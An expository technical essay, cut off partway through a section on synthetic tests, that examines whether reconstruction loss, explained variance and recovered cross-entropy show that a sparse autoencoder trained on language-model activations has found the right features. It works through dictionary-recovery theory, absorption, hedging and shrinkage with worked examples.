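# Reconstruction loss, explained variance and recovered cross-entropy as evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features

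## What the three scores measure and in what sense they are self-referential

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that people can study. Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual numbers, called neurons, are poor units of study because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how neural networks compute, look instead for directions in the space of activations.

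The search for features with a sparse autoencoder rests on two hypotheses. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) states the linear representation hypothesis in its usual form, that deep learning models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be orthogonal and some must overlap. If only a few concepts are present in any one input, it may be possible to undo the overlap by finding a short list of directions whose weighted sum reproduces the activation.

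An SAE learns to produce such lists. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, write the basic version as an encoder, a decoder and a training loss:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and the ReLU function sets every negative entry of $z$ to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by a learned direction, a column of $W_D$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. One entry of $z$ together with its direction is a latent, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. (Many papers call latents "features", but whether a latent corresponds to any feature of the model is in dispute here.) The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction.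 The second penalises the summed size of the latents' activations, as a stand-in for the number of active latents, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly. Training also needs a constraint on the lengths of the decoder's columns. Without one, the optimiser could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns by the same factor, which would leave $\hat{x}$ unchanged.

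This procedure uses no concept labels. The training signal consists of the activations and a preference for describing each one with few features, and researchers hope that the right concepts will emerge as a by-product.

The designs that recur in the literature differ mostly in the rule that makes a latent active:

- A ReLU SAE is the version above. Its penalty has a side effect known as shrinkage: the latents' activations come out systematically too small.
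- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE applies the same budget to a whole batch of inputs, so that one input can use more latents than another.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a threshold, passes values above it unchanged and zeroes the rest.
- A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside the large one and trains each of them to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it, which encourages general concepts in the innermost set.
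- A Matching Pursuit SAE picks latents one after another, each time fitting what the earlier picks left over; *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) fixes the number of steps at 64.

### The formulas

Reconstruction loss is the mean squared distance $\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$ over a set of activations. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which varies widely between models and layers, so most papers divide it by the total variance. The quotient is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and explained variance is what remains:

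$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0, and one that reconstructs every activation exactly scores 1. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, report a "normalized" squared error that uses the same baseline, so it equals the FVU.

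*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use a slightly different formula, with the variance of the error in the numerator instead of its mean square. The two numerators differ by the squared length of the average error, because $\mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2 = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(e_j) + \lVert \mathbb{E}\,e\rVert^2$ for any error vector $e$. If an SAE's reconstructions are all off by the same vector, that error lowers the score only under the standard definition. The gap should be small when the decoder bias is well fitted, but readers who compare numbers across papers need to check which formula each paper uses.

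Explained variance is also an average with very unequal weights. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is an average of the FVU along separate directions, each weighted by its share of the total variance. If one direction carries 90% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, but captures only half of the remaining variance, the explained variance is 95%.

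Sparsity has its own measure. $L_0 = \mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the average number of latents active on one input, and lower means sparser.

Recovered cross-entropy brings in the language model itself. Cross-entropy is the model's loss in predicting the next token. The experimenter runs the model three times over the same text: once untouched (loss $H_{\text{orig}}$), once with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of the activation (loss $H^*$), and once with the activation knocked out, usually by setting it to zero (loss $H_0$). The score is

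$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

A reconstruction that does not raise the model's loss scores 1, and one that raises it as much as the knock-out does scores 0. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, reports loss figures for Google's Gemma-7B model. At layer 20, the untouched model has a loss of 2.54, and zeroing the residual stream (the running vector to which every layer adds its output) raises it to 19.59. A reconstruction that left the loss at 2.88 would score 98%, in large part because the zeroed baseline is so bad.

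### Reading a sparsity–fidelity frontier

The fidelity scores mean little without $L_0$. Karvonen and colleagues include as a baseline principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. With all components kept, it only rotates the coordinates, so it reconstructs the activation perfectly with an $L_0$ about as large as the activation's number of dimensions.

Researchers train a family of SAEs at different sparsities and plot each one's fidelity against its $L_0$. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for SAEs with 8,192 latents on the small model Pythia-160M. Raising the sparsity weight $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 1.8 lowers $L_0$ from about 160 to about 23 and explained variance from 0.75 to 0.53. One design beats another if it has higher fidelity at the same $L_0$, or lower $L_0$ at the same fidelity. A design whose curve lies above the other's at every sparsity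 is a "Pareto improvement", the phrase papers most often use to announce a new architecture.

The comparison is fair only if the dictionaries are of similar size. Gao and colleagues note that a larger dictionary is a looser bottleneck, so it reaches a low error more easily whatever the quality of its latents. In the limit, the frontier stops making sense, because an infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$ could reconstruct perfectly by devoting one latent to every possible activation, yet be what they call "completely structure-less and uninteresting". The same incentive exists at ordinary sizes.

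### Degrees of self-reference

A score is self-referential when it uses no outside standard for the latents and either evaluates a dictionary with the objective used to train it or depends only on the reconstruction. The three scores are self-referential to different degrees.

Reconstruction loss is the clearest case of self-reference, because the SAE is trained to minimise it. For a TopK SAE it is the main training loss, alongside an auxiliary term that keeps latents from going permanently silent. For a ReLU SAE it is one of two terms, and the other approximates $L_0$, so the frontier plots one training term against the quantity that the other approximates. Evaluating on fresh text, as is standard, guards against memorised training data but still applies the criterion the SAE was trained on.

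Explained variance adds no evidence beyond reconstruction loss. The total variance of a fixed set of activations is constant, so explained variance is a linear function of reconstruction loss with a negative slope. Any two dictionaries therefore rank in the same order on both scores, and a paper that reports gains in both is reporting the same gain twice. Explained variance does give a readable scale, from no better than predicting the mean to perfect reconstruction, and a rough way to compare layers whose activations differ in size.

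Recovered cross-entropy is less self-referential than the other two scores. Most SAEs are not trained on it, though some designs include the model's output error in the loss. It also depends on the later layers of the model and the text to be predicted, both of which are outside the autoencoder. An error in a direction that barely affects the later layers hardly changes the score, while a small error in a direction they depend on can change it a lot, so the score weights errors by their effect on the model's predictions. In practice, it adds limited information beyond squared error. With sparsity held fixed and only dictionary size varied, Gao and colleagues found a power law between squared error and the damage to the model's predictions. The relation broke in some of their tests, for instance when they changed $k$ after training, and TopK SAEs did better on downstream loss than their squared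 error alone would predict.

Recovered cross-entropy depends only on $\hat{x}$, so two SAEs that give the same reconstruction for every input get the same score, however different their latents. For example, suppose a model represents an object's colour (red or blue) and shape (square or circle) with four orthogonal directions, and every activation is the sum of one colour direction and one shape direction. One dictionary contains those four directions and uses two latents per input. Another, of the same size, has one latent for each combination (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) and uses one latent per input. Both reconstruct every activation exactly, so both have zero reconstruction loss, an explained variance of 1 and a recovered cross-entropy of 100%.

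But only the first dictionary has a latent for "red", and it ranks lower on the frontier because its $L_0$ is 2 and the other's is 1. The ReLU penalty also favors the second dictionary, because with directions of unit length, the active latents sum to 2 in the correct dictionary and to $\sqrt{2}$ in the other. Karvonen and colleagues list this composition, in which independent concepts fuse into one latent, among the known problems with sparsity as a proxy.

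*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its training method aims to let newly fitted linear readouts recover information from the reconstruction. According to the paper, the method's formal guarantee does not imply that the model's own frozen weights can use the reconstruction, or that labelled concepts are concentrated in a few latents. Recovered cross-entropy is evidence about whether the frozen weights can use the reconstruction, but none of the three scores is evidence about whether concepts are concentrated in a few latents.

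### Three senses of a correct concept

"The right features" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own outside standard.

The strictest sense is agreement with the true features, the directions that actually generate the activations. Testing for it requires knowing the generator, which is possible only if the experimenter built it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does so with synthetic data: it pairs the $L$ learned directions $w_j$ with the $N$ true ones $d_i$, one to one, in the best available matching, and averages their similarity:

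$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{matching}} \lvert w_j^{\top} d_i \rvert$$

A second score counts how many latents track distinct true features, since several latents can track the same one. Explained variance is reported separately and can differ sharply from these scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a synthetic case with an explained variance of about 0.67 and almost no true features recovered. For a real language model, there is no list of true features to match against, and it is only a hypothesis that such a list exists.

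Correctness can also mean agreement with human concepts, as assessed with labels or by a judge. In sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues take a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review, find the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and train a simple classifier on those latents alone. If one latent is enough for high accuracy, the dictionary has isolated the concept. In their other method, which needs no list of concepts, a language model describes a latent from passages that activate it, and a judge model uses the description to predict which of 14 unlabelled passages activate the latent. Probing covers only concepts that somebody has thought to label. Gao and colleagues, who ran a version with 61 datasets, acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

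The last sense concerns the variables that the model itself uses. The test is whether changing particular latents changes the output as predicted. RAVEL, a test that Karvonen and colleagues adopt, encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies selected latent values from Tokyo to Paris, and inserts the result into the model. If the latents separate the attributes properly, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the intended change succeeds and how well unintended changes are avoided. Recovered cross-entropy also involves an intervention, but it replaces the whole vector at once, so it cannot attribute the effect to any particular latent.

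Success in one sense does not guarantee success in another. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that how interpretable the latents are to humans may correlate only weakly with whether the autoencoder has found the causally meaningful directions. A model could compute with quantities that nobody has a word for, and a concept that is easy to detect in an activation may play no part in what the model does next.

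### The frontier as headline evidence

Papers that propose new SAE designs nevertheless tend to lead with the frontier. The Gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) set much of this pattern. Gated SAEs decide which latents are active separately from estimating how strongly, and apply the sparsity penalty only to the first step, which removes most of the shrinkage. The paper's opening figure plots recovered cross-entropy against $L_0$ for Gemma-7B, with the Gated SAE curve above the baseline's. Gated SAEs take up to 1.5 times as much compute to train, so to keep the comparison fair, the paper gave the baseline a 50% larger dictionary. At many sites in the models, Gated SAEs matched the baseline's recovered cross-entropy with half the $L_0$.

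They also checked the latents by hand, because an SAE can score well on both metrics and still be useless for interpretability. Raters, nearly always blind to the design, judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B as interpretable, uninterpretable or "maybe". On a scale from 0 to 2, the Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and a one-sided test did not reject equality ($p = 0.06$). The authors concluded that both kinds of latent were similarly interpretable. The improvement is modest given that $L_0$ was halved, but the raters were the authors and their colleagues, and a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

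*Aligned Training* is a 2026 example of the practice. Brzozowski and Chung force each latent's encoder and decoder directions to have an inner product of exactly one. Their first experimental result is a Pareto improvement in explained variance and recovered cross-entropy across two models, three dictionary sizes and four sparsity penalties. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes a dictionary that takes less storage, also plots recovered cross-entropy against $k$ as its frontier. However, Brzozowski and Chung say that reconstruction quality "is a proxy metric" and add an outside test. They delete the latents that carry a spurious cue such as gender, then measure how well a profession classifier does on balanced data. On Pythia-160M, their method does better than standard training at every sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training does slightly better up to an $L_0$ of about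 110, a range that includes most of the sparsities used in practice.

The habit has practical causes. When Karvonen and colleagues timed their own evaluations on a consumer graphics card, the basic fidelity and sparsity scores took nine minutes per SAE with no set-up, while RAVEL took 45 minutes after another 45 of set-up. The alternatives have also been imprecise, since description-based scoring often fails to tell one architecture from another and probing results are noisy. Authors with a new design need a clear winner, and a frontier gives them one, along with smooth curves.

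Karvonen and colleagues regard the sparsity–fidelity curve as "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. Gao and colleagues had already written that the end goal was to find features useful for applications, not to improve the frontier. The toy case of colours and shapes shows why the curve is not sufficient. "Necessary" should be read narrowly, as requiring some minimum of fidelity, because a dictionary that leaves much of the activation unexplained can hardly be a complete account of what the model represents. The dictionary with the best curve may still not be the most correct, since in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark Matryoshka SAEs come out slightly behind on the frontier but well ahead on tests of whether separate concepts occupy separate latents.

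## What theory says about inferring correct features from good reconstruction

The case for the three scores depends on the limit on active latents. Without a limit, a dictionary unrelated to the true features can reconstruct an activation perfectly, as principal component analysis does. If the limit is tight, a dictionary with wrong directions has too few active latents per input to compensate for them, so its error should be high. If this always held, a low error at a low $L_0$ would be good evidence that an SAE had found the true features, which can't be observed directly.

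A two-dimensional case makes the argument plausible. Suppose two true features have orthogonal unit directions, exactly one of them fires on each input, and the SAE may use one latent per input. The correct dictionary reconstructs every input exactly. A dictionary rotated by an angle $\theta$ leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$ on every input, about 0.12 at 20 degrees. It could remove this error only by using two latents per input and allowing negative coefficients, which would double its $L_0$. Either way, its trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction is worse than the correct dictionary's.

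### Theorems on recovering a dictionary

Long before large language models, signal processing researchers asked whether data built from sparse codes determine the dictionary that produced them. Given samples $y = Dz$, where the dictionary $D$ and the sparse codes $z$ are both unknown, they look for conditions under which the samples determine $D$ up to the order and scale of its columns. The samples can never determine order and scale, because the codes can compensate for a change in either.

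Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, considered all dictionaries that reproduce the samples exactly and looked for the one with the smallest summed coefficients, the quantity that a ReLU SAE penalises. Their main theorem covers a basis, which has as many directions as there are dimensions. Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of all the others, and its value follows a Gaussian distribution. The directions may overlap, but only so much. For each direction, take the inner products with all the other directions and compute the length of that list of numbers; the largest such length is $\mu_2$. With $K$ directions and $N$ samples, the theorem requires

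$$\mu_2 < 1 - p - \sqrt{\frac{\pi K}{2N}}$$

Sparser features therefore tolerate more overlap. Once $N$ exceeds a constant times $K \log K$, the true dictionary is very likely a local minimum, so any small change to it raises the penalty. A better solution could still exist further away. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extended the local result to dictionaries with more directions than dimensions.

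Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, ruled out distant alternative solutions as well, again for a square dictionary, independent features and no noise. With about $n \log n$ samples in $n$ dimensions, any exact factorisation whose most active latent fires no more often than the most active true feature almost certainly matches the true solution up to order and scale. The proof makes the intuition about misaligned dictionaries precise. If two features fire on mostly different samples, a mixture of them is nonzero on nearly all the samples where either fires. Each true feature is active on at most 10/9 of the expected number of samples, while every mixture is active on more than 11/9 of that number, so the sparsest patterns are the true ones. Spielman and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm whose guarantee holds for up to roughly $\sqrt{n}$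 active features per sample.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proves the theorem closest to what SAE users need. It allows noise and more features than dimensions. Suppose a candidate dictionary of the right size reconstructs every sample to within $\varepsilon$, using at most $k$ columns per sample. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, each of its columns lies within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of a true column, after reordering and rescaling. A badly misaligned dictionary of this size therefore cannot reconstruct well at that sparsity. If the candidate is somewhat too wide, the theorem still guarantees recovery of some of the true columns, but its width must be limited to exclude trivial solutions.

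### Where language models depart from the conditions

Independence is the least realistic of the assumptions. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "noun" and "starts with C". Whatever activates a feature for Canada also activates the feature for countries. Garfinkle and Hillar do not need independence, but they do need each feature to be the only one common to all the combinations of features in which it appears. A feature for Canada that never fires without "country" violates this condition, because "country" is also in all of those combinations.

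The number of samples required is another obstacle. Garfinkle and Hillar's general guarantee requires $m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$ samples for $m$ features with $k$ active. For 16,384 features with 32 active, that is about $10^{105}$ samples, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens. Spielman and colleagues' result needs far fewer samples, but it assumes the independence that language lacks.

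The remaining gaps concern the SAE. Both early theorems allow coefficients of either sign, whereas the latents of a ReLU SAE are never negative. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) report in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, as a result, trained dictionaries often contain a direction and its near-opposite, and that such pairs break the usual limits on overlap. The theorems also assume the best sparse code for each input. Finding that code is intractable in general, and an SAE approximates it with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Activations are also unlikely to be free of noise. Gao and colleagues found that their scaling laws fitted much better with an error term that remains however wide the SAE is, and suggested unstructured noise as one explanation.

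These conditions are sufficient, so failing to meet them does not prove that recovery fails. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) makes no assumption about how the data arise and derives requirements that any dictionary must meet if it minimises the standard loss, squared error plus summed coefficients, with the best possible codes. Independent sparse features meet these requirements. If turning one feature off leaves the range of the others unchanged, the loss keeps the features separate. But an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that turns on only while another latent is active. The argument for inferring correct features from good scores therefore holds for features that vary freely but fails for hierarchical concepts, which are common in language.

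### Different dictionaries with equal scores

Even when the true dictionary is optimal, other dictionaries may score equally well. In the colours and shapes example, two dictionaries had equal reconstructions but different $L_0$. One can also easily construct dictionaries that tie on every measure, including $L_0$.

Suppose two features, with directions at 0 and 90 degrees, always fire together, each with a magnitude between 1 and 2. Every activation then lies in a wedge between about 27 and 63 degrees, and any two latents whose directions enclose that wedge can reproduce all the activations exactly with positive coefficients. Latents at 25 and 65 degrees have zero error and an $L_0$ of 2, as does the true pair, so the two dictionaries tie on all three scores. More data would not help, since every new activation falls in the same wedge. The ReLU penalty is lower for the wrong dictionary.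 For an activation with both magnitudes at 1, the coefficients sum to 2 in the true dictionary and to about 1.5 in the narrower one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always co-occur. A similar ambiguity arises when a single direction carries most of the variance.

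The ambiguity can persist even when the dictionary is fixed. Nelson and colleagues prove that, with some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder can be matched by another that is equally accurate but activates different latents on a non-negligible share of inputs. Two researchers with such a dictionary could agree on every direction and score but disagree about which concepts are present in a sentence. The theorem does not establish how often SAE training produces such dictionaries.

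Nelson and colleagues also look for conditions that would remove the ambiguity. They define an SAE as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, and they regard this as a prerequisite for finding any true features, since two runs that disagree cannot both be right. Their main condition concerns the latents that occur in pairs of observed codes. For any vector $z$ that uses only those latents, the reconstruction must have nearly the same length as the code:

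$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

In effect, directions that occur together or in place of one another must be close to orthogonal. Researchers can check this on a trained SAE without knowing the true features. The account of Nelson and colleagues relies on low reconstruction error, this near-orthogonality, dense sampling of the data and varied co-occurrence of concepts. The fidelity scores don't measure the last three.

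*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports a more optimistic result from other researchers, who studied TopK SAEs with zero error and exactly $k$ active latents. The spark of such an SAE's dictionary, which is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, must exceed $2k$, and the paper concludes that the learned features are unique. However, no SAE on a language model reaches zero error, and a spark above $2k$ guarantees only that each activation has one sparse code in a given dictionary. In the example of colours and shapes, the dictionary of separate attributes uses $k=2$ and has no linearly dependent columns, while the dictionary of combinations uses $k=1$ and has a spark of 4. Both dictionaries meet the condition, so it can't be used to tell which one contains the right concepts.

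### One active latent and the cost of width

Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent is the extreme result of a pressure that the ReLU penalty exerts at any width. Let an activation $x$ be a sum of unit directions $w_i$ with positive coefficients $z_i$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\sum_i z_i = \sum_i \lVert z_i w_i \rVert \;\ge\; \Bigl\lVert \sum_i z_i w_i \Bigr\rVert = \lVert x \rVert$$

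A latent that points at $x$ needs a coefficient of only $\lVert x\rVert$. So for exact reconstructions, a dedicated latent never incurs a larger sparsity penalty than a combination of latents, and it incurs a smaller one whenever the combined directions differ. Only the limited number of latents keeps the SAE from giving every activation its own. Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries also finds that each ray of data (each direction that occurs in the activations) gets its own latent. He connects this to feature splitting, where a single latent for base64 text in a small SAE is replaced in a larger one by separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. The split reflects the SAE's width and is not evidence that the model lacks a general feature for base64.

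The limit is unreachable in practice for data without structure. If activations pointed evenly in all directions of a 768-dimensional space, a sparse autoencoder that activates one latent per input would need roughly $10^{383}$ latents to explain 90% of the variance. Real activations cluster, however, and a latent dedicated to a tight cluster can be worthwhile at ordinary widths.

One reply is to replace $L_0$ with description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the activations, counting the dictionary, the identities of the active latents, their coefficients and any remaining error. A dictionary with one latent per activation then saves nothing, because sending the dictionary amounts to sending the data. Counting the dictionary's size also favours the right dictionary in simple cases. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary of attributes has 20 latents and a dictionary of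 combinations has 100. Naming one colour and one shape takes $\log_2 10 + \log_2 10 \approx 6.6$ bits, the same as naming one of 100 combinations, so the dictionary of combinations has the longer description only because it contains 80 more directions.

How much the dictionary's size counts depends on the amount of data. At 16 bits per number and 768 dimensions, 80 directions take about a million bits. Spread over a billion tokens, that is a thousandth of a bit per token, which a tiny gain in fidelity could outweigh. Description length therefore rules out the infinite dictionary but only weakly penalizes a moderate number of unnecessary latents. It also does nothing to prevent errors that leave the dictionary's width unchanged. Absorption is the clearest example.

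### Absorption

Suppose feature A represents "country" and feature B represents "Canada". A fires on 20% of inputs, and B fires on 5%, always together with A. Both have a magnitude of 1, and their directions, $a$ and $b$, are orthogonal. The true dictionary has one latent for each feature. An alternative dictionary has one latent with direction $a$ that fires only when A occurs without B, and another with direction $a + b$ that fires when both occur.

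| | True dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Direction $a$ fires on | 20% of inputs | 15% of inputs |
| Second latent | $b$, on 5% | $a + b$, on 5% |
| $L_0$ | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average ReLU penalty | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations without error, but the absorbed one is sparser, so it has the better place on the frontier. A ReLU encoder can easily produce it by subtracting the B component of the activation from the A component for the first latent, which gives 1 for A alone and 0 when B is present. Someone who relied on the "country" latent would then systematically miss a quarter of the inputs that mention a country.

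With fixed magnitudes, the absorbed dictionary is exact. When magnitudes vary, a single latent along $a+b$ no longer fits every input, but the true dictionary still fails to minimise the ReLU loss. Call the coefficients of the two features $z_A$ and $z_B$, and tilt the second latent slightly towards $a$, by an amount $\varepsilon$:

$$z_A a + z_B b = (z_A - \varepsilon z_B)\,a + z_B\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}\;\cdot\frac{b+\varepsilon a}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

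The reconstruction stays the same, but the sum of the coefficients changes by $z_B(\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2} - 1 - \varepsilon)$, which is close to $-\varepsilon z_B$, so the penalty falls. This works because A is always active when B is, so A's coefficient can decrease slightly without turning negative, as long as A is never vanishingly weak relative to B. If B sometimes fired alone, the tilt would add an unwanted component of $a$ on those inputs. This is the reason behind Dorrell's rule that no optimal latent turns on only while another is active.

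Description length does not favor the true dictionary here. The true and absorbed dictionaries each have two latents and distinguish the same three cases (neither feature, A alone, A with B), so an ideal code needs 0.88 bits per input for either. A simpler code that records each latent separately needs 1.01 bits for the true dictionary and 0.90 for the absorbed one.

Dorrell's theory describes ideal solutions, but real SAEs have restricted encoders and imperfect training, so he checked whether trained SAEs meet his conditions. They meet them on the dataset they were trained on, but violate them more as the test data become less similar to it. This fits the view that the training objective and dataset shape relations between latents that users might otherwise attribute to the language model.

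### Hedging

In absorption, the true dictionary reconstructs perfectly but is less sparse than the one the SAE learns. In hedging, the true dictionary has higher reconstruction error than the learned one at equal $L_0$. Hedging occurs when the SAE has too few latents, or is allowed to activate too few at once, to represent all the features present.

Take a single latent and two features with orthogonal unit directions $f$ and $g$. On 20% of inputs $f$ occurs alone, on another 20% both occur, and on the rest neither does. Give the latent the best possible coefficient on each input. If it points along $f$, it reconstructs the inputs with $f$ alone perfectly and misses all of $g$ on the others, for an average squared error of 0.20. If it turns by an angle $\theta$ towards $g$, the error becomes

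$$E(\theta) = 0.2\,\sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the new error on inputs with $f$ alone, and the second is the remaining error on inputs with both. The sum reaches its minimum of about 0.076 where $\tan 2\theta = 2$, at about 32 degrees. Explained variance rises from 0.50 to 0.81, and $L_0$ is 0.4 for both directions. The best latent is the leading principal component of the data (without subtracting the mean), a mixture that corresponds to neither feature.

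A rotation that raised the error when the features fired one at a time lowers it when they fire together. The theorems rule this out by assuming independent or sufficiently varied features and enough latents to represent them. In this example, adding a second latent would not recover the true features either, because the SAE could use one latent for $f$ alone and the other for $f+g$. That gives zero error at an $L_0$ of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the correct pair, so absorption would replace hedging.

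Negative correlations also cause mixing. When an SAE has no latent for a feature, the decoder's bias can supply the average amount of that feature. If another feature's presence makes the missing one less likely than average, the latent for the other feature lowers the error by subtracting some of the missing one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso illustrate this with a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter". Since most pairs of topics in a large body of text rarely occur together, such components could affect very many latents.

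Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the choice of $L_0$ affects which features an SAE learns, and that plots of reconstruction against sparsity are not a sound way to judge SAEs. In synthetic data with 11 active features on average, an SAE limited to an $L_0$ of 5 had a squared error of 2.73 using the mixed directions it learned, compared with 4.88 using the true ones. A training method that found the true dictionary would therefore look worse than its competitors at every $L_0$ below the correct value, and nobody knows the correct value for a language model.

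### A closed-form result on shrinking and vanishing features

Absorption and hedging put wrong directions in the dictionary. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that an SAE can report the wrong features even when its directions are right. In their model, $n$ true features have non-negative values $x$, all independent and with the same distribution, and each is zero with probability $S$. A matrix $W_p$ with fewer rows than columns compresses them into the activation $W_p x$. The SAE has no biases and no sparsity penalty, and its encoder matrix $W$ is the transpose of its decoder, so its loss is

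$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert W_p x - W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(W W_p x)\bigr\rVert^2$$

They also assume that features which share dimensions form regular shapes, such as two opposite directions on a line or three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Under these assumptions they derive the solution $W = W_p^\top$, up to the order of the latents and any unused ones. The decoder then contains exactly the true directions, and the latents take the values $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_p^\top W_p x)$.

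Those values can be far from $x$. In one of their examples, the first of three features has its own dimension and the other two point in opposite directions along a second one. True values of (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) produce the activation (0.5, 0.2), and the latents are (0.5, 0.2, 0). The reconstruction is exact, but the second feature has shrunk to a fifth of its true value, the third has disappeared, and the first wrongly appears to be the strongest. No encoder could reliably recover the true values from this activation alone, because true values of (0.5, 0.2, 0) would produce the same activation. In a second example, with three directions 120 degrees apart, true values of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) leave a single active latent at 0.3. The squared reconstruction error is a quarter of the activation's squared length.

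Full recovery follows when $S$ approaches 1 and no two directions have a positive inner product. Two features then almost never fire on the same input, so nothing interferes. This requires far fewer than one active feature per input on average, whereas SAEs trained on language models usually have dozens of active latents per input.

The claim that $W_p^\top$ minimises the loss is too strong, however. The proof shows that the average error is zero at this solution, but that does not make it a minimum. The claim is false for wide ReLU SAEs, which the theorem covers. An SAE with one latent for the positive half of each coordinate axis and another for the negative half has twice as many latents as dimensions. It reconstructs every activation exactly but contains no information about the features, whereas the true directions leave an error in the example with three directions. The theorem also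 assumes a restrictive geometry. In a space of $d$ dimensions, at most $2d$ directions can exist without a positive inner product between any two, and the superposition hypothesis supposes many more features than that.

The examples do not depend on the disputed claim, and neither does an identity that Cui and colleagues derive for an SAE with the true directions. The error in the features is $e = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(W_p^\top W_p x)$. The reconstruction loss is the average of $\lVert W_p e\rVert^2$, but the error that matters for interpretation is the average of $\lVert e\rVert^2$. In the example with opposite directions, $e$ is (0, 0.8, 0.8) and $W_p e$ is zero. Whenever a model has more features than dimensions, some errors in the features cancel in this way and add nothing to the reconstruction loss.

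## Tests on synthetic data where the true features are known

Theory shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features, but not how often trained SAEs do so. Researchers can measure this directly on synthetic data, at least in the settings they have tried, because they know which features generated the activations. They can measure both explained variance and how well the same SAE recovers the true features, then check whether the first predicts the second.

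Three such experiments cover quite different conditions. In the table, "overlap" is the typical cosine similarity between a feature and the feature closest to it.

| | *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | *SynthSAEBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True features | 3,200 | 50 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 100 | 768 |
| Features active per input | 20 | 11 | 34 |
| Overlap | about 0.35 | 0 | about 0.15 |
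| Firing | independent | correlated | correlated and hierarchical |
| Latents in the SAE | 3,200 | 50 | 4,096 |

### Recovery with the correct width and sparsity

The SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* had settings that nobody could choose for a language model, because the number of latents and the target $L_0$ both matched the generator. Each activation was a sum

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

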